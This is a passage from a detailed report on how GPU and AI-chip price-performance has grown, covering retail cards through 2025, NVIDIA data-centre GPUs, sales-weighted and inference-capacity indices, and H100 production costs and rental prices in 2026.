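| Frontier series, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 | 2.69 years |
| Used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 | 2.00 years |
| All with a usable FP16 speed | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69–3.62 | 2.91 years |

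Hobbhahn and Besiroglu considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible, and settled on about 2.5.

The machine-learning cards are those that appeared both in the dataset and in a collection of 75 papers on milestone AI systems. The older ones offered middling value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories began spending more on top cards. If so, part of the trend reflects a change in buying habits. Even a small change could be enough, because doubling every 2.07 years instead of every 2.46 makes value only 1.7 times higher after ten years, while cards released at the same time could differ in value by more than a factor of ten.

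The frontier series, which takes the best-value card in each month, grew more slowly than the full set. At the fitted rates, price-performance rose 34-fold at the frontier and 68-fold across all cards over fifteen years, so the ratio between the best card and the typical card halved. That ratio cannot keep shrinking indefinitely, because the average can never exceed the best. The frontier's doubling time of 2.95 years is therefore safer for a long forecast, even though it rests on far fewer cards.

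In the FP16 subset, speed per dollar grew faster than speed, so later cards in the subset were cheaper on average. Part of the FP16 trend may come from the format spreading to cheaper cards. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also discarded the FP16 speeds of 20 cards because they looked like errors, at about one-sixtieth of the cards' FP32 speeds. The discarded speeds may have been correct, since NVIDIA built most of its GTX 10 gaming cards to run FP16 at one sixty-fourth of their FP32 speed. Leaving them out was still reasonable, because an owner could run the same calculation in FP32.

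Two of Sun and colleagues' rules could also have affected the trend. They calculated a card's speed from its base clock, which it can sustain, while manufacturers calculate peak speed from a higher boost clock. Cards from before about 2012 had no separate boost clock, so this rule lowers only the newer cards' speeds and slightly lengthens the doubling time. The clock speeds they quote for NVIDIA's GTX 980 and GTX 1080 are boost clocks, however, so they may not have followed the rule consistently. They also counted only one chip on cards with two, which would halve the card's price-performance if they divided that chip's speed by the price of the whole card.

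To check for selection effects, Epoch AI also fitted a trend to the speeds of 1,848 cards, including those without a known price, and found almost the same trend. The priced cards therefore probably got faster at a typical rate, though their prices may still have been unusual.

### What a straight line assumes

Fitting a straight line gives a constant doubling time even if the real one changed. If price-performance had doubled every 1.25 years for the first five years and every 3.7 years for the next ten, a straight-line fit to evenly spaced data would still give a doubling time of about 2.5 years. Epoch AI's result is therefore an average pace for 2006 to 2021 and weak evidence that growth was exponential throughout.

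The confidence interval also depends on that assumption, because it covers uncertainty about the slope of the line but not about whether the line should bend. It may also be too narrow, because many cards of the same generation share a chip and so are not independent observations. Commenting on the forum version of the study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a reader thought the data looked different before 2008 and estimated by eye that the doubling time since then was more than four years. In reply to a different question, the authors said their preliminary, very uncertain view was that growth was more likely to slow down than speed up.

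Sun and colleagues found reasons to expect some slowing. GPU clock speeds tripled from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, which they considered the most important reason GPUs became faster. The best cards' power use doubled from about 150 watts to 300 by around 2010 to 2012, then levelled off as it approached the limits of air and water cooling. Chips also became larger, which raises their cost because more of them have defects. Speed per watt doubled only every three to four years, so the limit on power held back graphics cards much as it did supercomputers.

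One of the study's authors later wrote that the result was still accurate "in a narrow technical sense" but might have misled readers. He explained that FP32 was the wrong format for modern machine learning, because FP32 performance figures leave out the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. The result had led him to believe that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought, and that most progress came from spending more on training. He still thought spending mattered most, but now believed that effective computing power was probably growing faster than Moore's law.

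His correction concerns which speed to measure. It doesn't make the FP32 trend wrong for programs that need FP32.

### Cards released since 2020

Our World in Data still gave 2.5 years as the current doubling time in January 2025, although the data behind that figure ended in 2021. The organisation's own FP32 chart is more recent, but it does not extend the retail record because it includes only GPUs used to train large AI models or designed for machine learning.

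The record can be extended directly from card specifications. Peak FP32 speed is the number of arithmetic units times the clock speed, times two because a fused multiply-add counts as two operations. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 21,760 units running at 2.407 GHz, which gives 104.8 teraFLOPS. The table uses manufacturers' peak speeds and nominal launch prices. The RTX 50 card prices come from Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026).

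| Card | Launch | Launch price | Peak FP32 speed (teraFLOPS) | GigaFLOPS per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 3080 | September 2020 | $699 | 29.8 | 43 |
| NVIDIA RTX 3090 | September 2020 | $1,499 | 35.6 | 24 |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | October 2022 | $1,599 | 82.6 | 52 |
| AMD RX 7600 | May 2023 | $270 | 21.4 | 79 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 | 104.8 | 52 |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | March 2025 | $599 | 48.7 | 81 |
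| NVIDIA RTX 5060 | May 2025 | $299 | 19.2 | 64 |
| AMD RX 9060 XT, 8 GB | June 2025 | $299 | 25.6 | 86 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5050 | July 2025 | $249 | 13.2 | 53 |

Price-performance has improved unevenly among NVIDIA's most expensive cards. It more than doubled in the two years from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090, but barely improved with the RTX 5090, which is 27 per cent faster than the RTX 4090 and costs 25 per cent more. The RTX 5090's power limit is also 28 per cent higher, at 575 watts. The doubling time is 1.8 years when measured from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090 in 2022, and 3.8 years when measured from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090 in 2025.

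The best performance per dollar among the cards in the table doubled in 4.7 years, from 43 gigaFLOPS per dollar in September 2020 to 86 in June 2025. In constant dollars, the doubling time was 3.6 years. At the pace of Epoch AI's frontier series, performance per dollar would have tripled over the same period. Almost all of the gain had occurred by May 2023, when the RX 7600 came out. The RX 9060 XT, released two years later, offered only 8 per cent more performance per dollar.

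The RTX 50 and RX 9000 families were still current in November 2026, when TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) surveyed the market. HotHardware's *Best GPU Options To Buy As NVIDIA RTX 50 Prices Surge 41%* (2026) expected a lot of new hardware around a trade show in January 2027. New graphics cards then could end the flat stretch since 2023, which may partly be a long gap between generations.

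### Two instructions at once

September 2020 is an awkward starting point because NVIDIA had just changed how its chips handle FP32. The RTX 3080 cost $699, the same as the RTX 2080 of 2018, but its peak FP32 speed was three times the older card's 10.1 teraFLOPS. Half of the RTX 2080's main arithmetic units handled floating-point numbers and the other half handled only integers. In the RTX 3080, the second half could handle either, which doubled each processing block's peak FP32 speed.

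A program that does only FP32 arithmetic gets the full benefit of the change. A program with one integer instruction for every three FP32 instructions becomes only 1.5 times as fast, because the integer work takes up units included in the peak FP32 figure. The change came after AI Impacts' data ended in January 2020 but before Epoch AI's ended in 2021, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

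AMD doubled its peak figures in another way with the RX 7000 cards, released from late 2022. Each arithmetic unit can start two FP32 instructions at once, but only if the software can pair two that do not depend on each other and meet certain other restrictions. AMD's published speeds count both. If only one is counted, the RX 7600 drops from 79 gigaFLOPS per dollar to 40, and the RX 9070 XT from 81 to 41. Both are then slightly worse value than the RTX 3080 was in 2020.

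The comparison starts in 2017 to avoid beginning just after a jump. AI Impacts found that the best launch price that year was 3 cents per gigaFLOPS in 2019 dollars, and offered $20 to anyone who could find a lower one. Nobody had claimed the money by March 2020. The table compares that price with the best launch price in mid-2025 under three counting rules, also in 2019 dollars.

| Counting rule | Best card in mid-2025 | Cost per gigaFLOPS | Gain since 2017 | Doubling time |
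|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published peak speeds | RX 9060 XT | 0.93¢ | 3.2-fold | 4.7 years |
| One instruction at a time for AMD | RTX 5060 | 1.24¢ | 2.4-fold | 6.3 years |
| As above, and half of NVIDIA's units | RX 9060 XT | 1.85¢ | 1.6-fold | 11.5 years |

In AI Impacts' launch-price series, price-performance doubled every 3.8 years from 2007 to 2020. Based on published peak speeds, growth since 2017 has been only a little slower, and the difference is uncertain because the starting price is rounded. If the true starting price was 3.5 cents, the doubling time since 2017 is 4.2 years. With stricter counting, the slowdown is much larger.

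The last row understates the speed of NVIDIA's cards, whose extra units can run any FP32 instruction, but the middle row is a reasonable estimate for software that rarely pairs instructions on AMD's cards. Retail FP32 gains have therefore probably slowed since 2017, and published speeds understate the slowdown. Neither counting rule affects programs that run mainly on tensor or matrix units, for which gains have been much faster.

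### Launch prices and street prices

All these figures hold only if people can buy cards at launch prices, which they often cannot do in a shortage. In 2018, TechSpot reported that buying a card at its recommended price had been nearly impossible for a year. AI Impacts attributed the 2017 price rise to demand from cryptocurrency miners. The rise had little effect on the long-run trend. FP32 prices fell at a rate of tenfold in about 16 years up to the end of 2016, and tenfold in 17 years over the whole record.

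The RTX 50 cards went through a similar cycle. They were scarce and expensive at first, but by late 2025 many sold below their launch prices, according to PC Gamer's *The latest graphics cards are all increasing in price* (2026). Tom's Hardware recorded a low of $479 for the RTX 5070, 13 per cent below its launch price of $549. Prices then rose sharply during a worldwide memory shortage. The lowest available price for an RTX 5080 rose from $990 in November 2025 to $1,268 early the next year. Kundu reported in *A $5,000 RTX 5090?* (2025) that most RTX 5090 models cost between $2,500 and $3,500 around the turn of the year.

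TechSpot found that graphics card prices had risen 35 per cent in the three months to November 2026. The cheapest RTX 5050 in the United States cost $420, 68 per cent more than at launch, which reduced its price-performance from 53 to 31 gigaFLOPS per dollar. This was an extreme case, as the card's average markup across ten countries was 41 per cent.

Even the street price depends on how it is measured. TechSpot uses the cheapest card in stock, while HotHardware mainly gives medians. For the RTX 5060, which launched at $299, HotHardware reported a median price of $470 but found one for about $360. It also put the RTX 5090 at 2.35 times its launch price, or roughly $4,700. At that price the card offers 22 gigaFLOPS per dollar, less than the RTX 3090 did at its launch price in 2020. The RX 9070 XT remained better value at $730, with 67 gigaFLOPS per dollar, but the RX 7600 offered 79 at launch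 in 2023.

A series of street prices that ended in late 2026 would therefore show retail price-performance falling, even though the chips had not changed. If price-performance doubles every 4.7 years, a 35 per cent price rise cancels about two years of progress. Most of that loss would disappear if prices returned to their earlier level, whereas a loss caused by slower progress in chip design would remain.

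## Data-centre AI chips

In a 2024 keynote, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed a thousandfold gain in AI speed per data-centre GPU over eight years. That is a doubling every 0.8 years, about three times the pace at which retail cards improved. People call the trend Huang's law, by analogy with Moore's law.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared Huang's law with the specifications of 102 GPUs. They object that the law rests on only five GPUs or chip designs and mixes number formats, so it overstates past progress and is a poor basis for a forecast.

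### Where the thousandfold gain came from

The claim compares the P100 of 2016, which reached 19 teraFLOPS in FP16, with the B200 of 2024, which reaches 20,000 teraFLOPS in FP4 with sparsity. As a rough estimate from the specifications, going from FP16 to FP4 accounts for a factor of four, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Sparsity accounts for another factor of two. The B200 also joins two pieces of silicon, called dies, into one GPU, while the P100 had one die.

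The effect of tensor cores is harder to isolate. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in 2017 NVIDIA's first GPU with tensor cores was 5.1 times as fast in FP16 as AMD's best GPU, which had only ordinary arithmetic units. If that ratio fairly measures what tensor cores added, the gain divides as follows.

| Source of the gain, 2016–2024 | Factor |
|---|---|
| FP4 instead of FP16 | 4 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
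| Two dies instead of one | 2 |
| First generation of tensor cores | about 5 |
| Everything else | about 13 |

"Everything else" includes smaller transistors, faster clocks, higher power and later improvements to the tensor cores. It accounts for a 13-fold gain in eight years, which is a doubling every 2.2 years, close to the pace of Moore's law. The other four changes together account for an 80-fold gain.

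Performance per dollar rose much less than a thousandfold, because prices also rose and some of the speed gain depends on number formats and sparsity that not every program can use. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after inflation, and is about 200 times as fast when each chip's speed is multiplied by the number of bits in its format. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, a doubling about every 1.7 years.

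### Why those gains are hard to repeat

An ordinary arithmetic unit does one multiply-add at a time. For each multiply-add, the chip has to issue an instruction and fetch the numbers, which can take more energy than the arithmetic.

Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, so the chip can share that overhead among many multiply-adds. The first tensor cores multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third. The product has 16 entries, each of which takes four multiply-adds, and a tensor core did all 64 in one clock cycle. It also read fewer numbers, because the two matrices contain 32 between them, whereas 64 separate multiplications would read 128.

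Multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds but only 2n² input numbers, so larger blocks use each number more times. The benefit of enlarging the blocks shrinks quickly, however. Suppose the overhead of an instruction takes nine units of energy and a multiply-add takes one. A multiply-add with its own instruction uses ten units in total. When the 64 multiply-adds in a 4×4 matrix multiplication share one instruction, each uses 1.14 units, nearly a ninefold improvement. An 8×8 multiplication, with 512 multiply-adds, lowers this only to 1.02. Once the overhead is almost gone, further gains have to come from arithmetic that uses less energy or from more arithmetic units.

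The gains from shorter number formats will run out even sooner. FP32 has about four billion possible bit patterns, FP16 has 65,536 and FP4 has 16. Halving the number of bits three times, from 32 to 4, can make a chip eight times as fast. Only two more halvings are possible, to two bits and then to one, and they could add at most a factor of four. Getting the full factor would require networks to work with numbers that can take only two values. Converting a network's numbers to a shorter format can already reduce its accuracy, and the conversion adds work.

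Sparsity has a similar limit. NVIDIA's version works only if at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. Skipping more multiplications would require setting more of the network to zero.

Some of the gain also came from sacrificing FP64 speed. The FP64 speed of NVIDIA's best GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. In 2025, AMD's top data-centre GPU was 63 times as fast in FP64 as NVIDIA's. Del Sozzo and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA reused the transistors for shorter formats, because AI does not need the precision. NVIDIA cannot repeat this gain once it has removed most of the FP64 units.

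### NVIDIA's GPUs since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues' dataset covers NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each specification, using peak speeds without sparsity and launch prices in nominal dollars. Where a GPU has tensor cores for a number format, they used the tensor-core speed.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
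| FP32 speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
| FP64 speed, GPUs with many FP64 units | 40% | 2.05 years |
| FP64 speed, GPUs with few FP64 units | 20% | 3.79 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 years |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Memory capacity per dollar | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
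| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 7.8% | 9.2 years |

FP16 price-performance doubled every two years, much more slowly than Huang's law might suggest. If programs could always use sparsity, it would have doubled every 1.7 years. Among GPUs with few FP64 units, FP64 price-performance took more than 14 years to double.

The per-dollar figures are based on less data than the others. NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals, so Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. Among those 68, release year explains only about half of the variation in price.

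The most powerful GPU of each year became faster than the typical one but also more expensive. Launch prices of these top GPUs rose 23 per cent a year, so their FP16 and FP32 speed per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly than that of the full set. A chart of their speeds would make NVIDIA's progress look better than a chart of their speed per dollar.

The FP16 series also changes what it measures, which is a larger problem for forecasters. It uses FP32 speeds for NVIDIA's GPUs from before 2016, which had no FP16 hardware, then switches to FP16 on ordinary units and, from 2017, to FP16 on tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the two switches together raised the measured speeds roughly tenfold. Treating that as a one-time gain and removing it raises the doubling time over the whole 18 years from 1.43 to about 1.9 years for speed, and from 2.0 to about 3.2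 years for speed per dollar. The 3.2-year figure is close to the three years that Epoch AI found for the best-value retail cards in FP32.

The FP32 series has a similar break in 2020, when NVIDIA's tensor cores began to support a format called TF32. TF32 covers the same range of values as FP32 but keeps fewer digits, so programs that need full FP32 precision have not had the gains in the table.

The treatment of tensor cores also explains much of the disagreement with earlier work. In 2023, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, and estimated from limited data that FP16 on tensor cores was about ten times as fast as ordinary FP32. Epoch AI analysed tensor speeds separately from ordinary ones and included chips from several makers. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that FP16 speed grew by 36 per cent a year in Epoch AI's data and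 62 per cent in their own. FP32 speed per dollar grew at almost the same rate in both, at 30 and 31 per cent a year respectively.

Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two kinds of unit because both compete for space on the chip. This is a reasonable way to describe what NVIDIA's customers received, but separating them is safer for a forecast, because the arrival of tensor cores raised the growth rate for a few years and cannot happen again. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth will continue at the rates they measured, since shorter number formats and multiple dies may soon bring diminishing returns.

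### What the average dollar bought

A list of GPUs gives a rarely sold model the same weight as one that brought in billions of dollars. Epoch AI avoids this with a sales-weighted average for each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The formula is

performance per dollar = Σ(TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ(priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

where unitsᵢ is the number of chips of type i sold in the quarter. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed times the bit width of the format. The series covers 24 types of chip from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, and uses constant dollars.

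At the trend rate of 49 per cent a year (45 per cent in nominal dollars), price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. But it grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year. The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip, shows why. Blackwell is NVIDIA's chip generation after the H100's, and the table counts its GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | H100 and H200 share of spending | Blackwell share of spending |
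|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 48% | 0% |
| 2023 Q2 | 0.87 | 63% | 0% |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 70% | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 86% | 0% |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | 72% | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 70% | 0% |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 71% | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 51% | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 21% | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 14% | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 7% | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 1% | 79% |

An exponential fitted to the first six quarters has a doubling time of ten years, and one fitted to the last six has a doubling time of one year. This difference is weak evidence of hyperexponential growth, because average performance per dollar rose mainly as buyers switched to Blackwell. The GB200's own performance per dollar hardly changed after its launch, and the average rose by only 2.5 per cent in the last quarter, when the switch was nearly complete.

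A single change of chip generation can produce this pattern even if the long-run pace is steady. A record that began with the switch would have shown a slowdown instead. Epoch AI's twelve quarters of data include only one full change of generation, and the confidence interval around the trend cannot correct for having so few.

Epoch AI prices Amazon's and Google's chips near cost because the companies built them mainly for their own data centres. This makes the chips look like better value and contributed to the flat stretch in 2023. In early 2023, chips other than the A100, H100 and H200, many of them Google's, accounted for 31 per cent of spending. Their share fell to 13 per cent by the end of the year, which lowered average price-performance even though no chip had become worse value. The price-performance of the A100, H100 and H200 alone improved by about 15 per cent a year from early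 2023 to mid-2024.

Export controls also lowered the average. NVIDIA designed the H20 mainly for sale to China under American limits on chip speed, and it offers a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It made up about 10 per cent of spending in mid-2024 and again in early 2025, but disappeared from the series by the end of that year, which added slightly to the apparent acceleration.

Cost-based prices affect the average less at the end of the series. Leaving out Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.32 to 2.18. Cost-based prices matter more when comparing individual chips. The v6e scores 5.88, two and a half times the GB300's score, but if an outside customer had to pay three times Google's cost, the v6e would score 1.96 and be worse value than the GB300. Cost-based prices could matter more in future, because shipments of Google's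 chips are rising fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter.

### The extra speed in FP4

Scoring by TPP normally prevents a jump when chips move to a shorter format. The B300 generation, which includes the GB300, is an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues list its speed without sparsity as 4,500 teraFLOPS in FP8 and 14,000 in FP4, 3.1 times as much. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 in FP8 but 56,000 in FP4.

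Epoch AI's score for the GB300 evidently uses FP4. The P100's 19 teraFLOPS in FP16 give it a TPP of about 300, so a score 200 times higher is roughly 60,000, far above what a B300 reaches in FP8. With the FP8 figure, the GB300's price-performance advantage over the P100 shrinks from 37-fold to about 24-fold, and the doubling time rises from 1.7 years to about two.

The effect on the sales-weighted series is just as large, because the GB300 took more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. If the GB300 has the same ratio between FP8 and FP4 as the B300, rating it in FP8 lowers the average for that quarter from 2.32 to about 1.9, which is no longer higher than in the third quarter. The fitted growth rate falls from 49 to about 40 per cent a year, a doubling every 2.1 years. This is close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' result for FP16 speed per dollar, although their data go back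 to 2007 and use different prices.

Developers who can run their models in FP4 get the extra speed, but the higher figure is a poor basis for extrapolation because much of the GB300's advantage over the GB200 comes from that one format. In FP16, the B300 is no faster than the B200.

### Memory bandwidth

All the growth rates so far assume that the arithmetic units are kept busy. They often wait for data, because memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. The standard tool for finding out which of them limits a program is the roofline model, which Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends for matching hardware to workloads. It sets the highest attainable speed at

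min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte),

where bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory each second, and operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic the program does on each byte it reads.

The H100 can do 990 teraFLOPS in FP16, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives its memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so it has to do about 295 operations for each byte it reads to run at full speed. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set in training. Each FP16 weight takes up two bytes and is used for one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. At that rate the H100 reaches only 3.35 teraFLOPS, about a third of a per cent of its peak. Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read the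 weights once for all of them, but it takes nearly 300 simultaneous requests to reach full speed.

Faster memory makes a chip better for this kind of work, even if its arithmetic is no faster. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but its memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second lets it generate replies up to 43 per cent faster when bandwidth is the limit. Epoch AI's price-performance series does not include this gain because it treats the two chips as one product with the H100's specifications. It groups them because NVIDIA's financial reports combine their shipments.

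NVIDIA's first data-centre GPU, released in 2007, needed only 4.5 operations per byte in FP32, compared with nearly 300 in FP16 for its latest ones. This ratio rose even though NVIDIA adopted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the processor, in 2016. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the relevant measure is bandwidth per dollar, which grew 7.8 per cent a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, doubling every nine years.

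However, the gap has not widened since the H100. The B200 has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and needs about 280 operations per byte to reach its peak FP16 speed, slightly fewer than the H100. In FP4 it needs four times as many operations per byte, but each byte holds four times as many numbers. Shorter formats therefore ease the shortage of bandwidth as well as speeding up the arithmetic, but there is a limit to how short they can get.

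Spending can also make up for slow progress per chip. Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 grew 4.1-fold a year. Most of that growth must come from the number of chips, since the bandwidth of a typical chip grows by only about a quarter a year. The same demand pushed HBM prices up sharply in early 2026, after AI chips had used over 90 per cent of the 2025 supply. A lasting price increase would further slow growth in bandwidth per dollar, regardless of arithmetic speeds.

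### Epoch AI's inference index

Running a trained model is called inference, and its cost depends on several properties of a chip. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once.

An agent works through a long task in many steps, and its model has to take account of everything that came before. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, each request in the index has 262,000 tokens of earlier text and about 1,000 new ones. The model keeps the results of processing the earlier text in a cache, which saves a lot of arithmetic but takes up a lot of memory. SemiAnalysis describes agentic inference as a problem for the whole system, because the cache can outgrow a chip's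 memory and then has to move between chips or to slower storage.

The number of requests a chip can hold at once can grow faster than its memory, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes on each chip and every request needs a 10-gigabyte cache. An H100, with 80 gigabytes, has room for one request. An H200, with 141, has room for seven, and a B300, with 270, has room for twenty. If the B300 also stores the weights and the cache in half as many bits, it has room for 47, nearly seven times as many as the H200, with less than twice the memory.

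In Li's model, the GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of the H200, a much larger difference than in peak 8-bit speed. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for running agents but only 50 per cent of its peak computing speed. Per unit of peak speed, Blackwell chips could therefore serve about 2.7 times as many requests as other AI chips.

The index has no prices, but Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar figures imply that a GB300 costs about 1.65 times as much as an H100. If the H200 costs the same as the H100, the GB300 serves nearly five times as many agent requests per dollar as the H200, but does only about one and a half times as many 8-bit operations per dollar. Buyers who use Blackwell to run agents may therefore have gained far more from it than the sales-weighted series shows.

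The fivefold figure is probably too high for real programs. The index assumes ideal software, and in Epoch AI's test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted rate. If the H200 did reach its predicted rate, the gain per dollar would be about 2.4-fold, no more than in Epoch AI's original series. If the H200 also fell short by half, the gain would still be fivefold.

Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.2 to 5.1. The figure covers all chips sold to date, so it reflects higher spending as well as better hardware. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold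 a year earlier, and the total cannot keep growing faster than the additions to it.

### Rubin and OpenAI's own chip

Epoch AI also projects that NVIDIA's next-generation Vera Rubin VR200 will have about 2.2 times the inference capacity of the GB300, a smaller gain than the eightfold increase from the H200 to the GB300. An index of agent capacity per dollar could therefore accelerate even more than the sales-weighted series during the move to Blackwell, then slow just as obviously.

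If Rubin costs 1.65 times as much as the GB300, the same proportional increase as from the H100 to the GB300, a dollar will buy only a third more inference capacity. If Rubin costs 2.2 times as much, a dollar will buy no more capacity than it does with the GB300.

Large AI developers are also designing their own chips. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the first test results for its inference chip, Jalapeño, in August 2026. On three open models, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems. But Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, and the Blackwell GPUs in those systems at 1,200 to 1,400. If actual power use follows those ratings, one Jalapeño does roughly 0.75 to 1.1 times as much work as one Blackwell GPU. Its price-performance then depends mainly on whether OpenAI can have it made for less than NVIDIA charges. OpenAI does not plan to deploy it widely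 until 2027, when it will compete with newer chips than those tested.

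## What an H100 costs to make, buy and rent

NVIDIA charges far more for a chip than it pays to make one, and the gap changes with the market. A chip's specifications stay the same after launch, so following one chip over time shows how much price alone can change price-performance. The H100, released in 2022, is a good choice because it has been on sale for years and several indices track its rental price.

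### Making and buying

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the production cost of an H200 at $3,480. The H200 is an H100 with 61 gigabytes more memory. Epoch AI assumes this type of memory costs $15 a gigabyte, so the extra memory adds about $900, and an H100 costs roughly $2,600 to make. That covers the processor, the memory, the packaging that joins them and the board, but not research, software or servers.

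NVIDIA's gross margin on the card (the share of the price left after production costs) is therefore about 90 per cent at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 price of $26,000. Epoch AI modelled the slow decline from $30,000 in 2023 using reported deals, and actual prices varied between buyers. The decline may have ended, as Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. However, Spheron rents out GPUs, so it gains if buying looks expensive.

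Large customers usually buy the chip in a server. SemiAnalysis put the price of NVIDIA's own eight-GPU H100 server at about $270,000, of which almost $190,000 was gross profit. The server price works out to about $33,750 per GPU, much less than the $49,200 estimate from applying Cottier and colleagues' allowance for server costs to a $30,000 card. A GPU bought in a server therefore probably cost less than the card price suggests.

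### Rent in 2026

The rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Until late 2025, most of the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as the Blackwell generation made computing cheaper. Some customers were renewing contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

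The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* relays a more moderate estimate for a similar period. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to rental indices, compares two that both stood near $2.63 in late May 2026. One had climbed steadily, while the other had jumped to about $3.20 and then fallen back. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October transactions averaged $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The cloud company Nebius had just raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

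SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to coding agents and image and video generators, which greatly increased demand, and to more expensive memory, which held back supply. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had increased, so some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new data centres.

Rents for newer chips then began to fall. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported that the B300's rent fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November. New American export rules had left Asian data centres with capacity they could no longer rent to Chinese companies. The B300 still cost 58 per cent more to rent than a year earlier. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reported that SpaceX, which rents out large clusters, had cut its Blackwell rates for smaller customers from about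 $15 to between $10 and $12 and was looking for a new tenant for 50,000 H200s.

The November fall in rents does not yet show that the shortage is over. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* contrasts the fall with a claim by Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that rents were still rising for large, well-connected clusters and falling only for those below about 5,000 GPUs. Musk has such large clusters to rent out, so his claim needs independent support.

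### The memory shortage

Memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* (Somala) breaks down the chip's production cost as follows.

| Part of the B200 | Cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 |
| Two processor dies | $900 |
| Everything else | about $500 |

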